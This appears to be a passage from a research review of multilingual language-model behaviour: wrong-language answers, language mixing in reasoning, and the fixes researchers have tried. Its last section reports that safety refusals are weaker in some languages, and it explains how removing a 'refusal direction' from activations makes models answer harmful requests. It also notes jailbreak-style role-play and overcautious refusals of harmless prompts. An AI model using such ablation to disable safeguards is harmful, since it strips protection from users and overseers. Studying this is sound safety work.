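| Inference test (XNLI) | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| Sentiment test | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 25.8 | 21.8 |

Choosing the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important did not change the average, so the selection method matters. The side effects look small on average, but the inference score fell from 51% to 46% in Chinese and from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to another model, improved, but this is hard to interpret because many of the original answers were in English.

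The tuned model's line accuracy averaged 98.0%, and the edit came within five points of it only in Chinese, Italian and Portuguese, although the paper describes the edit as matching multilingual tuning for most languages. Finding the neurons also requires the tuned model, so the method is more useful as an explanation than as a replacement for tuning.

In another experiment, setting Llama-3.1's English neurons to zero did not stop it from answering in English. Zeroing may have worked for Nie and colleagues because they chose neurons by their effect on the wrong token rather than by their activity on English text, or because their prompts already called for another language.

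### Right answers in the wrong language

A model can answer in the wrong language, get the answer wrong, or both. Suppose a user asks in Japanese how many apples remain when someone gives away 5 of 12. If the model correctly answers 7 but explains it in English, *LinguaMap* calls the failure a language consistency bottleneck. If the model explains in Japanese but arrives at 8, even though it can solve the problem in English, the paper calls the failure a multilingual transfer bottleneck.

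Qwen-3-32B mainly had the first problem. On school mathematics problems in English, French and Japanese, it solved 66.6% and used the right language in 65.6% of its answers. When the instructions were in English and only the problem was in the target language, it still solved 57.0%, but the share of answers in the right language fell to 6.8%. Part of this fall may reflect the scoring, which counts only the problem's language as right. A user who writes the instructions in English might be happy with an English answer, unless the instructions name a language.

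Bloom-7.1B, by contrast, answered questions about a text in the right language 98.3% of the time but scored only 4.2% for content.

The researchers then looked for these two abilities inside the models. They combined the logit lens with a comparison of activations for the same prompt in two languages, and divided the layers into three phases:

| Phase | Layers in Qwen-3-32B | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
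| Early | up to about 6 | Bring the languages into a shared representation |
| Middle | about 6–55 | Solve the task |
| Late | after 55 | Produce text in the output language |

In the middle phase, the average activations for English and Japanese prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.97. After layer 55, the similarity fell slightly and the target language's probability rose, but the probability did not rise when the instructions were in English. The phase boundaries mark where these measurements change. The early language signals in Claude and Qwen3-VL suggest that earlier layers at least partly determine the answer's language, and that the late phase then carries this out.

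To test whether the late layers are enough for a repair, the researchers fine-tuned only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B. They used 2,500 business questions in five languages, each with worked reasoning in the language of the question, and kept a fifth of them for validation. The results below are for other tasks, with the share of answers in the right language followed by the score for content:

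| Test | Before | All layers tuned | Last two layers tuned | Random layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one language | 65.6% / 66.6% | 99.5% / 90.5% | 99.2% / 86.8% | 65.9% / 0.1% |
| Mathematics, English instructions | 6.8% / 57.0% | 95.0% / 87.0% | 98.6% / 84.6% | 53.8% / 0.0% |
| Reading, English distractors | 42.0% / 15.8% | 76.0% / 17.8% | 97.6% / 18.1% | 37.8% / 0.0% |

Tuning the last two layers left the readings from earlier layers nearly unchanged. The collapse after tuning random layers is hard to interpret because a model that solves almost nothing is damaged in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the wrong layers for language control.

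The 20-point gain in mathematics is surprising if the middle layers do the reasoning, since the researchers left those layers unchanged. The training may have taught Qwen to write out its steps or present its answers better. Tuning Bloom's last layer brought 100% of its mathematics answers into the right language, but the model solved only 3.6% of the problems.

### Repairs by prompt, decoding, training and editing

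Changing the prompt is the easiest fix, and the position of the language instruction matters. Command R had an LPR of about 85% when the instruction was separate from the task, either before or after it, but 69% when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Adding one example to the prompt raised the model's overall cross-lingual LPR from 68.1% to 82.9% but lowered its monolingual LPR from 98.6% to 68.3%, probably because the example was in a different language from the question. A general warning against mixing languages only reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%.

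Less random decoding mainly reduces slips into the wrong language while the model is writing. When Marchisio and colleagues lowered Command R's temperature from 1 to 0, its monolingual word-level pass rate rose from 86.5% to 97.2%. But even when the model always took the most likely token, its cross-lingual LPR was only 74.1%, so most cross-lingual failures don't come from random sampling. Beam search, which compares several possible continuations, lowered the cross-lingual LPR to 68.4% with ten continuations.

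Zhang and colleagues' Language Confusion Gate intervenes more selectively. It is a small network that uses the model's final activation to predict which groups of scripts may come next, and it removes likely tokens from any other group before sampling. The researchers trained the gate on the model's own predictions, after dividing each token's score by the length of its row in the output matrix so that tokens with long rows had no advantage.

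In Qwen3-8B, the gate reduced answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%, and those with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, without lowering translation quality. It also made the model less likely to use legitimate English terms. On translations where Latin letters are acceptable, the share of answers containing them fell from 46.3% to 25.9%.

The gate can't distinguish Spanish from English, because both use Latin script. It also always permits the script of the preceding word, so it can prevent a switch but won't return an answer that is already in English to the right language. It is therefore useful when a model starts in the right language and later switches, but not when it starts in the wrong one.

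Training can correct both, but it may damage other abilities. Choo and colleagues' method, TLPO, limits the damage by training only at the confusion point. It takes the 16 most likely tokens there, gives each a reward $R_i$ for staying in the right language, and computes how strongly to encourage or discourage it:

$$A_i=\frac{p_i(R_i-\mu)}{\sum_j |p_j(R_j-\mu)|},\qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_j p_jR_j}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

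For example, suppose an English token has probability 0.5 and reward 0, and two Chinese tokens have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and a reward of 1 each. Then $\mu=0.5$, and the three values are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training discourages the English token and encourages the Chinese ones in proportion to their original probabilities, which helps preserve the model's preferences among correct words.

Choo and colleagues compared TLPO with ordinary fine-tuning on answers in the target language, and with DPO and ORPO, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers. The figures are averages over four models and four languages:

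| Training | No confusion, English ignored | Task accuracy | No confusion, English counted | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

TLPO had the best average on both criteria and lost the least accuracy. Suppressing all English reduced accuracy more than suppressing only other languages, possibly because some answers require English terms.

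Editing activations avoids retraining, but someone has to know the requested language in advance. The 100 neurons differ by language, and a steering vector pushes toward a language the developer has picked. That works for a service that always answers in French. A general chatbot would first have to determine which language each user wants, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 make that decision differently when a conversation changes language.

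## The language of a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Alibaba's QwQ, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the two can be in different languages. For example, a model may work through a Hindi question partly in English and then answer in Hindi. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning often mixed languages, while the answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. They suggest this happens because training usually rewards or corrects the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained.

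However, the model doesn't always switch back to the user's language for its answer. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1, a family of Qwen models fine-tuned on 1,000 English reasoning examples. The original Qwen models answered mathematics questions in the language of the question, but s1 wrote both its reasoning and its answers mainly in English.

### Switches between Chinese and English in QwQ

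Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave several models the 500 MATH500 problems in English and Chinese. They removed formulas and terms such as "sin" from the responses, then counted how often the remaining text switched between the two languages. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, switched at least once in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts but only 0.6% of those to English prompts.

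The responses to Chinese prompts contained 7.2 switches on average, but only 4.3% of their tokens were in English, so most of the English came in short insertions. Li and colleagues describe four kinds of switch:

| Kind of switch | Example |
|---|---|
| Short phrase | 因为除法会 undefined ("because the division becomes undefined") |
| Technical term | Cauchy 方程 ("Cauchy equation") |
| Stock phrase of reasoning | "wait a minute", followed by a check in Chinese |
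| Complete change | The model doubts its result and continues in English |

Short phrases were the most common kind of language switch, and some have an obvious advantage. "Undefined" is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, while its Chinese equivalents take two tokens and are more ambiguous. The model typically changed language completely on harder problems, which it often failed to solve even after switching.

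QwQ-32B-Preview is an extreme case. On the same Chinese problems, the later QwQ-32B switched in 29.2% of responses and DeepSeek-R1 in 27.1%.

### Whether switching improves accuracy

To test whether switching languages helps, Li and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English tokens when it answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points ($p=0.0017$). But on 118 problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. The researchers think the model is stronger in Chinese on such problems but switches to English out of habit.

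The drop on MATH500 shows that banning English harms this model, but not necessarily that switching languages helps it reason. A ban forces the model to replace a likely word with a less likely one, which could cause errors even if both languages were equally good for mathematics. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Banning equally likely Chinese words would show how much of the drop comes from replacing words in this way.

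They also tested individual switches by letting the model finish its response once with the switch and once without it. They did this for 2,670 natural and forced switches on the Gaokao problems. About 76% made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 14% helped and 10% hurt. Some of the helpful and harmful cases are probably due to chance, because changing any token can change the rest of a long response.

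Finally, they trained a probe to predict which language switches would help, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao problems. Each Gaokao test used only about a fifth of the 118 problems, so that gain is less than one more correct answer per test.

### Restricting the reasoning to one script

Wang and colleagues studied more languages and measured mixing as the entropy of the distribution of lines across languages. Reasoning in a single language scores 0. With natural logarithms, a response that is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French scores 1.03.

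By this measure, models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. The high rate for Chinese prompts in QwQ-32B-Preview is consistent with this, because a Chinese line with one English word usually still counts as Chinese. Mixing also increased with question difficulty. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the score rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. Some of this increase could be measurement error, since lines full of formulas are hard for a language identifier to classify.

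The researchers then restricted the reasoning to one script by blocking tokens from all others, and let the model write its final answer freely. They tested this on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs:

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Its own script | Latin script | Chinese script |
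|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |

The paper reports relative gains of "up to 110% in some cases", but its detailed results include one of 115%. This gain, the largest, is for the 70B model on Hindi puzzles, where accuracy rose from 33% to 71% with Latin script. Only Arabic, Hindi and Japanese gained substantially, and mostly from Latin script. Chinese script helped with Arabic but made little difference on average for Hindi and Japanese. English, French and Chinese gained almost nothing from any restriction and lost accuracy when the model had to use a foreign script.

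The gains may not extend to larger models or other tasks. Wang and colleagues tested script restriction only on these puzzles, and the full DeepSeek-R1 already solved at least 81% of them in every language and at every difficulty level, so it has much less room to improve.

For Hindi, unrestricted reasoning, which mixed languages, worked much better than reasoning in Hindi script alone, but reasoning in Latin script alone worked better still. The advantage therefore seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows well, presumably English, rather than from switching between languages.

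Wang and colleagues use the logit lens to connect language mixing to the model's internal representations. On Hindi puzzles, the top-ranked token in most layers of the 70B model was in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles became harder, the share of Latin script increased in both the layers and the written reasoning. Across three models and two languages, the correlations between these two shares ranged from 0.72 to 0.996.

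These correlations are consistent with an internal preference for English but don't establish that it causes the mixing. Each covers only seven levels of difficulty, and a model about to write an English word must favour that word in its last layers, which creates some correlation automatically. The lens can also exaggerate the role of English in the middle layers, as the dispute over pivot languages showed.

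### How training shapes the reasoning language

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. In GRPO, a common version of this method, the strength of the push for response $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

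If two of four responses are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0, the values are $+1$ for each correct response and $-1$ for each wrong one. Training applies a response's value equally to every token in it. If both correct responses happen to contain an English phrase, training makes that phrase more likely even if it didn't contribute to the answer.

Li and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. On Chinese problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched languages in 14.8% of responses, its instruction-tuned version in 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview in 77.4%. The researchers identify reinforcement learning as the critical stage but call this preliminary, because the models' training also differs in other ways.

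They also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. The share of responses with mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. The paper says that mixed responses consistently scored higher than monolingual ones, but at step 1,200 the monolingual responses scored 0.611 and the mixed ones 0.555. The reported percentages suggest about 64 responses per checkpoint, in which case only nine were monolingual at that step, too few for the comparison to show much either way.

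Fine-tuning on examples, without any reward for correct answers, can change the language a model reasons in, as it did for s1. At least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's reasoning were entirely in English. When it mixed languages, it usually quoted a phrase from the question and worked out its meaning in English. It could still use details of Japanese wording while reasoning in English. In one problem about fibre for a robe, it compared the original wording with a slightly different Japanese phrase that would have changed the answer.

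DeepSeek tried to control the reasoning language directly. It rewarded an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only for correct answers and the right format, and that model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, it first fine-tuned the model on examples and then added a reward for consistent language to the reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates.

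Rewarding a model for reasoning in the right language can lower its accuracy because the reward changes which responses score best. Suppose the total reward is the accuracy plus 0.1 times the share of reasoning in the right language. A style of reasoning with 90% accuracy and 60% of its text in the right language scores 0.96. A style with 88% accuracy and all of its text in the right language scores 0.98, so training favours it even though it is two points less accurate.

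DeepSeek found that rewarding a model for keeping its reasoning in one language reduced performance only slightly, though later papers often cite the result as evidence that language consistency harms reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the comparison, which used a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, not DeepSeek-R1 itself. Language consistency declined as training continued without the reward and remained stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The company accepted this loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

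The reward also doesn't eliminate mixing. Wang and colleagues still found it in DeepSeek-R1, and Li and colleagues found more switches there than in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suggest that this unexpected result may come from their always choosing the most likely token.

### Readable reasoning and its cost

A user who doesn't read English can't check a model's English reasoning. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when they reason in a requested language instead of English. It used 370 questions in 11 languages from AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (advanced science) and MGSM (school mathematics).

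The researchers first simply told the models which language to reason in. They then also started the reasoning for them, with a sentence in that language announcing that the model would think in it:

| Model and test | Requested language, instruction only | Requested language, with opening sentence | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
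| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |

One sentence is enough to keep nearly all the reasoning in the requested language, much as the first word of an answer can set the language of the rest. This lowers scores by up to 15 points on hard problems but by little or nothing on school mathematics in these larger models.

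The DeepSeek model's AIME averages cover every combination of question language and requested reasoning language, including English questions with requests for Thai reasoning. When the two languages were the same, as most users would want, the model complied about 67% of the time on AIME without the opening sentence. Compliance varied greatly between languages. The model reasoned in English 97% of the time when the question and requested reasoning language were both French, and in Chinese 80% of the time when both were Japanese.

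Making a model reason in Chinese instead of English can reduce its accuracy very little. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* forced the 14B version of s1 to reason about MGSM questions in each of 11 languages. On Chinese questions, it solved 89.2% when reasoning in Chinese and 89.6% in English. On English questions, it solved 96.8% when reasoning in Chinese and 94.4% in English, a difference of only six problems.

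Swahili was much harder. The model solved 44.4% of Swahili questions when it reasoned in Swahili and 59.6% when it reasoned in English. It solved 94.4% of the same questions when both the questions and the reasoning were in English, so most of the gap comes from understanding the Swahili questions rather than from the reasoning language.

In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning didn't remove the trade-off between reasoning in the requested language and accuracy. After fine-tuning on 100 examples per language, a 7B model reasoned almost entirely in Thai or Telugu when asked, and about 80% of the time in Japanese, but its accuracy fell. Using 250 examples recovered little of the loss. The researchers didn't test whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. If it doesn't, users can't rely on it to check the model's work.

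### Training data that narrows the gap

Qi and colleagues adapted a finished reasoning model, whereas Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, trained a small multilingual model of 3.35 billion parameters to reason in many languages from the start. Their training data combined English reasoning, translated reasoning in 44 other languages, and multilingual questions and answers without reasoning. Most of the 44 languages had fewer than 5,000 translated examples.

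For comparison, they trained the same base model on the same data but with all the reasoning in English. The table shows averages for questions in languages other than English:

| Test | Accuracy, English reasoning | Accuracy, user's language | Reasoning in the user's language, after multilingual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 | 95.2% |
| Following instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 | 96.8% |
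| Physical common sense | 72.3 | 70.7 | 98.3% |
| Cultural reasoning | 42.6 | 39.8 | 93.8% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.6 | 11.1 | 94.9% |

The model's score fell only slightly except in harder mathematics, where it fell by two fifths. Qi and colleagues also found the largest losses on hard problems and little loss on school mathematics, so the new training does not solve the hardest part of the trade-off. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that their models were not trained with reinforcement learning, which usually helps with competition mathematics.

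In their smaller experiments, raising the share of the ordinary questions and answers in the training mix from none to 10% increased the share of school mathematics reasoning in the user's language from 46% to 89%, and accuracy from 49% to 67%. These figures are for languages without any reasoning examples, so the model had learned to reason in the user's language from examples of answering in it. When ordinary questions and answers made up about 40% of the mix, the model increasingly skipped reasoning altogether.

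Models also reasoned in the user's language more often when their training covered more languages. After training on reasoning in English and one other language, they did so for 14% of school mathematics questions asked in languages that had no reasoning examples in the training data. With English and ten other languages, they did so for 60%. Merging separately trained models made the reasoning revert to English, and adding the other languages after English training lowered accuracy.

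Reinforcement learning could undo some of this progress. Mofakhami and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning drifted toward English as accuracy rose, especially in languages with little training data. A consistency reward reduced the drift but again lowered accuracy.

### A useful strategy or a by-product of training

Li and colleagues interpret language switching as a strategy that models adopt because it improves reasoning. Alternatively, training may reward correct answers without controlling the language, so models keep whatever habits appear in successful responses. Both explanations predict that switching will increase during reinforcement learning, so the increase doesn't show which is correct.

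Training two otherwise identical models, one with a reward for consistent language, is a fairer test than banning English in a finished model, because the rewarded model can adapt to the restriction. DeepSeek ran the closest comparison to this and found comparable mathematics performance with and without the reward. The 5.6-point drop in QwQ-32B-Preview may therefore be largely due to that model's learned dependence on English phrases. Most individual language switches on the Gaokao problems also made no difference to the result.

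The evidence thus suggests that switching between Chinese and English is a by-product of training, though some switches are useful, such as those for short technical terms. For languages that a model knows less well, moving to English can help, as the Hindi puzzles and Swahili problems show. But this benefit comes from reasoning in English, so a model can gain it without switching back and forth.

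## Refusal of harmful requests across languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons, and much of this training is in English. A model may refuse a request in English but answer the same request in another language. The language of a request can therefore affect whether a model refuses, as well as which language it answers in. Researchers have looked for the cause in the activations that precede a refusal, and some have tried to extend the English safeguards to other languages by steering the model.

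### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored models for safety on 670 English prompts and 2,010 prompts in three other languages, with 1 as the best score. The published averages for all four languages include English. Taking it out gives:

| Model | English | Average of the other three languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
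| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The two best models show no gap on this test, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored slightly higher outside English. The gap can be much larger in languages with little training data. In *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. *LSR* used only 14 prompts per language, but the model still refused about eight fewer in Igala than in English.

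Some models are also less safe in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese has far more training data than languages such as Igbo. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that supported its aim. When Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page, 44% of its answers to English requests were harmful, compared with 76% for Chinese and 80% for Igbo. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 47%, 71% and 70%.

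Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a test of national security risks. Models generally gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. The prompts used tactics such as role-play to get around refusals. When the researchers removed these tactics, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models became less safe in Korean than in English. Part of the original result may therefore be because the tactics work less well in Korean.

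A model can also give fewer harmful answers because it doesn't understand the request. In four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Nawal and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test, these models correctly summarised 99.2% of the harmful goals in English but only 10.0–48.4% in the other four languages. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, therefore gives a low safety rating to an answer that avoids harm only because it is incoherent or off topic.

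Models can also refuse harmless requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in 12 languages. One model refused 94% of harmful requests in English but 74% in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests about equally often in every language but wrongly refused 13.0–23.7% of harmless prompts outside English, compared with 6.4% in English. Such wrongful refusals are rare on ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 2.0% of these questions in Zulu and none in English, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages.

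### One refusal direction for many languages

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in English depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. If $H$ is a set of harmful prompts, $S$ a set of harmless ones and $h(x)$ the residual stream after prompt $x$ at a chosen layer, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h(x).$$

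Removing this direction from the activations makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse more.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the direction is the same in other languages. They translated English prompts into 13 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They used models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families. They gave each model 572 harmful prompts per language, translated the answers back into English, and used a classifier to judge whether the model had complied.

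Removing the English direction sharply increased compliance in every language in which the model normally refused. The researchers then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and removed each from three models. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% in the other languages too, whichever language the direction came from. Adding a direction reduced compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B answered no harmful prompts in most languages, though it still answered 28% in Yoruba.

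These results suggest that the languages share a mechanism for refusal, not just that English controls the others. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel. In a related result, *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that directions from Chinese and English prompts had their strongest effect at closely matching layers and positions in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

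However, Wang and colleagues computed each direction only from harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse. The parallel directions are therefore weaker evidence about the harmful prompts that don't trigger the refusal mechanism, which create the gap.

### A shared mechanism with a weak input

A small calculation shows how two languages can share a refusal direction but have different refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's coordinate along the direction is above 2, and that coordinates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the effect of adding 1.5 to every request in the other language:

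| Requests | Average coordinate | Refused | Refused after adding 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 4 | 98% | |
| Harmful, other language | 2.5 | 69% | 98% |
| Harmless, other language | 0 | 2% | 31% |

The refusal mechanism works the same way in both languages, but harmful requests in the second language produce a weaker signal, so more of them fall below the threshold for refusal. Adding a constant to the signal restores the refusals but also makes the model refuse many harmless requests, because it raises the signal equally for both kinds of request.

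To measure how far apart they are in real models, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For a prompt whose average distance is $a$ to prompts in its own group and $b$ to those in the other, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table compares the average score with the share of harmful prompts that two of the models answered:

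| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, answered | Llama-3.1-8B, separation | Gemma-2-9B, answered | Gemma-2-9B, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

English has the best separation in both models. As expected, Gemma gave more harmful answers in languages with weaker separation. Llama didn't follow this pattern. Its Yoruba prompts are better separated than its German ones, yet it answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The researchers attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful prompts forming an unusually compact group.

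The silhouette score may measure the refusal signal poorly, because it uses the whole activation and refusal depends mainly on one direction. The positions of individual prompts support the explanation more directly. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the refused ones. Moving refused requests toward the answered group made the model comply with 20–70% of them, and the opposite change restored nearly all refusals.

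### Transfer to and from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. The model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

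These starting points complicate the comparison, because a model that already answers 92% of harmful prompts can hardly answer many more. Ivanova therefore measures how much of the remaining room each direction uses up when it is removed:

$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}},$$

where $c$ is the share of harmful prompts answered. Removing the English direction raised this share in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977, so $\Delta=0.098/0.121=0.81$. Applying the formula to all the reported shares gives:

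| Source of the direction | Effect on English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction reduces refusals in all four languages, and the Belarusian one works well in English and Belarusian. The Bashkir and Tajik directions have little effect in those two languages or make the model refuse more. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak safeguards don't reliably control refusal in any language. That is too strong for Tajik, whose direction achieved 63% of the possible reduction in refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. The results for prompts in Bashkir and Tajik are also less certain, because the model initially refused only about 69 of the 572 prompts in Bashkir and about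 46 in Tajik.

A weak direction may partly reflect how researchers compute it. When a model rarely refuses in Tajik, they have few Tajik refusals from which to estimate the direction. The relevant signal may also be in another layer. At the layer used in the experiment, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were more similar several layers later. For Tajik, the similarity was greatest several layers earlier.

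Adding the English refusal direction reduced harmful answers from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but left many in Bashkir (88% to 41%) and Tajik (92% to 43%). Harmful and harmless prompts were much less separated in those two languages, with silhouette scores of 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.36 in English. This fits the idea of a weak input, but the study covers only one model. Poor translations could also make harmful requests harder for the model to recognise, and Ivanova could check the machine translations only through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

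### From detecting harm to refusing in Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) followed a request through more of the model. They studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages, with prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts as before, but interpreted it as a signal that the request is harmful. For the refusal itself, they computed a second difference, between responses in which the model refused and those in which it complied.

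The harm signal was nearly the same in all six languages. At layer 11 (of 19, numbered from 0), its direction in English had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with its direction in the Indian languages. The second difference was almost at right angles to the harm signal and grew much larger toward the model's final layers. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in every language, and that the gap arises later, when the model has to turn detection into a refusal.

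However, the harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages. Its length was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the others. A measure from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) combines length and direction by asking how much of the English signal another language retains:

$$\frac{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{English}}}=\cos(r_{\text{English}},r_{\text{other}})\,\frac{\lVert r_{\text{other}}\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{English}}\rVert}.$$

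For Sarvam, the cosine is 0.90, but the signal in Indian languages is roughly 53–60% as strong as in English. The model may therefore detect harm in all six languages but pass on too weak a signal in five of them.

Steering experiments by Kompella and Mahajan suggest that refusal in the model they tested builds up over the course of its written reasoning. When they strengthened the harm signal at every step of the response, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. With a random vector of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. Strengthening the signal for a single step had no lasting effect because the change faded within a few layers.

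Another possible cause is that the languages use different experts late in the model. For each language and layer, the researchers found the ten experts whose use was most closely correlated with harmful prompts. In layer 11, English shared five to seven of these with each Indian language. In the last layer, it shared at most two, and the average overlap was no higher than chance. The languages may therefore share a harm signal in the middle of the model but rely on different experts to turn it into a refusal, and those experts might work less well in some languages.

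This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not switch these experts on or off to see whether the gap changed. Bandarkar and colleagues found that expert selection depends strongly on language in late layers, so some overlap would be lost even if the experts had nothing to do with refusal. But the experts associated with particular categories of harm still had an overlap of about three times chance in the last layer, which suggests that language doesn't explain the whole drop.

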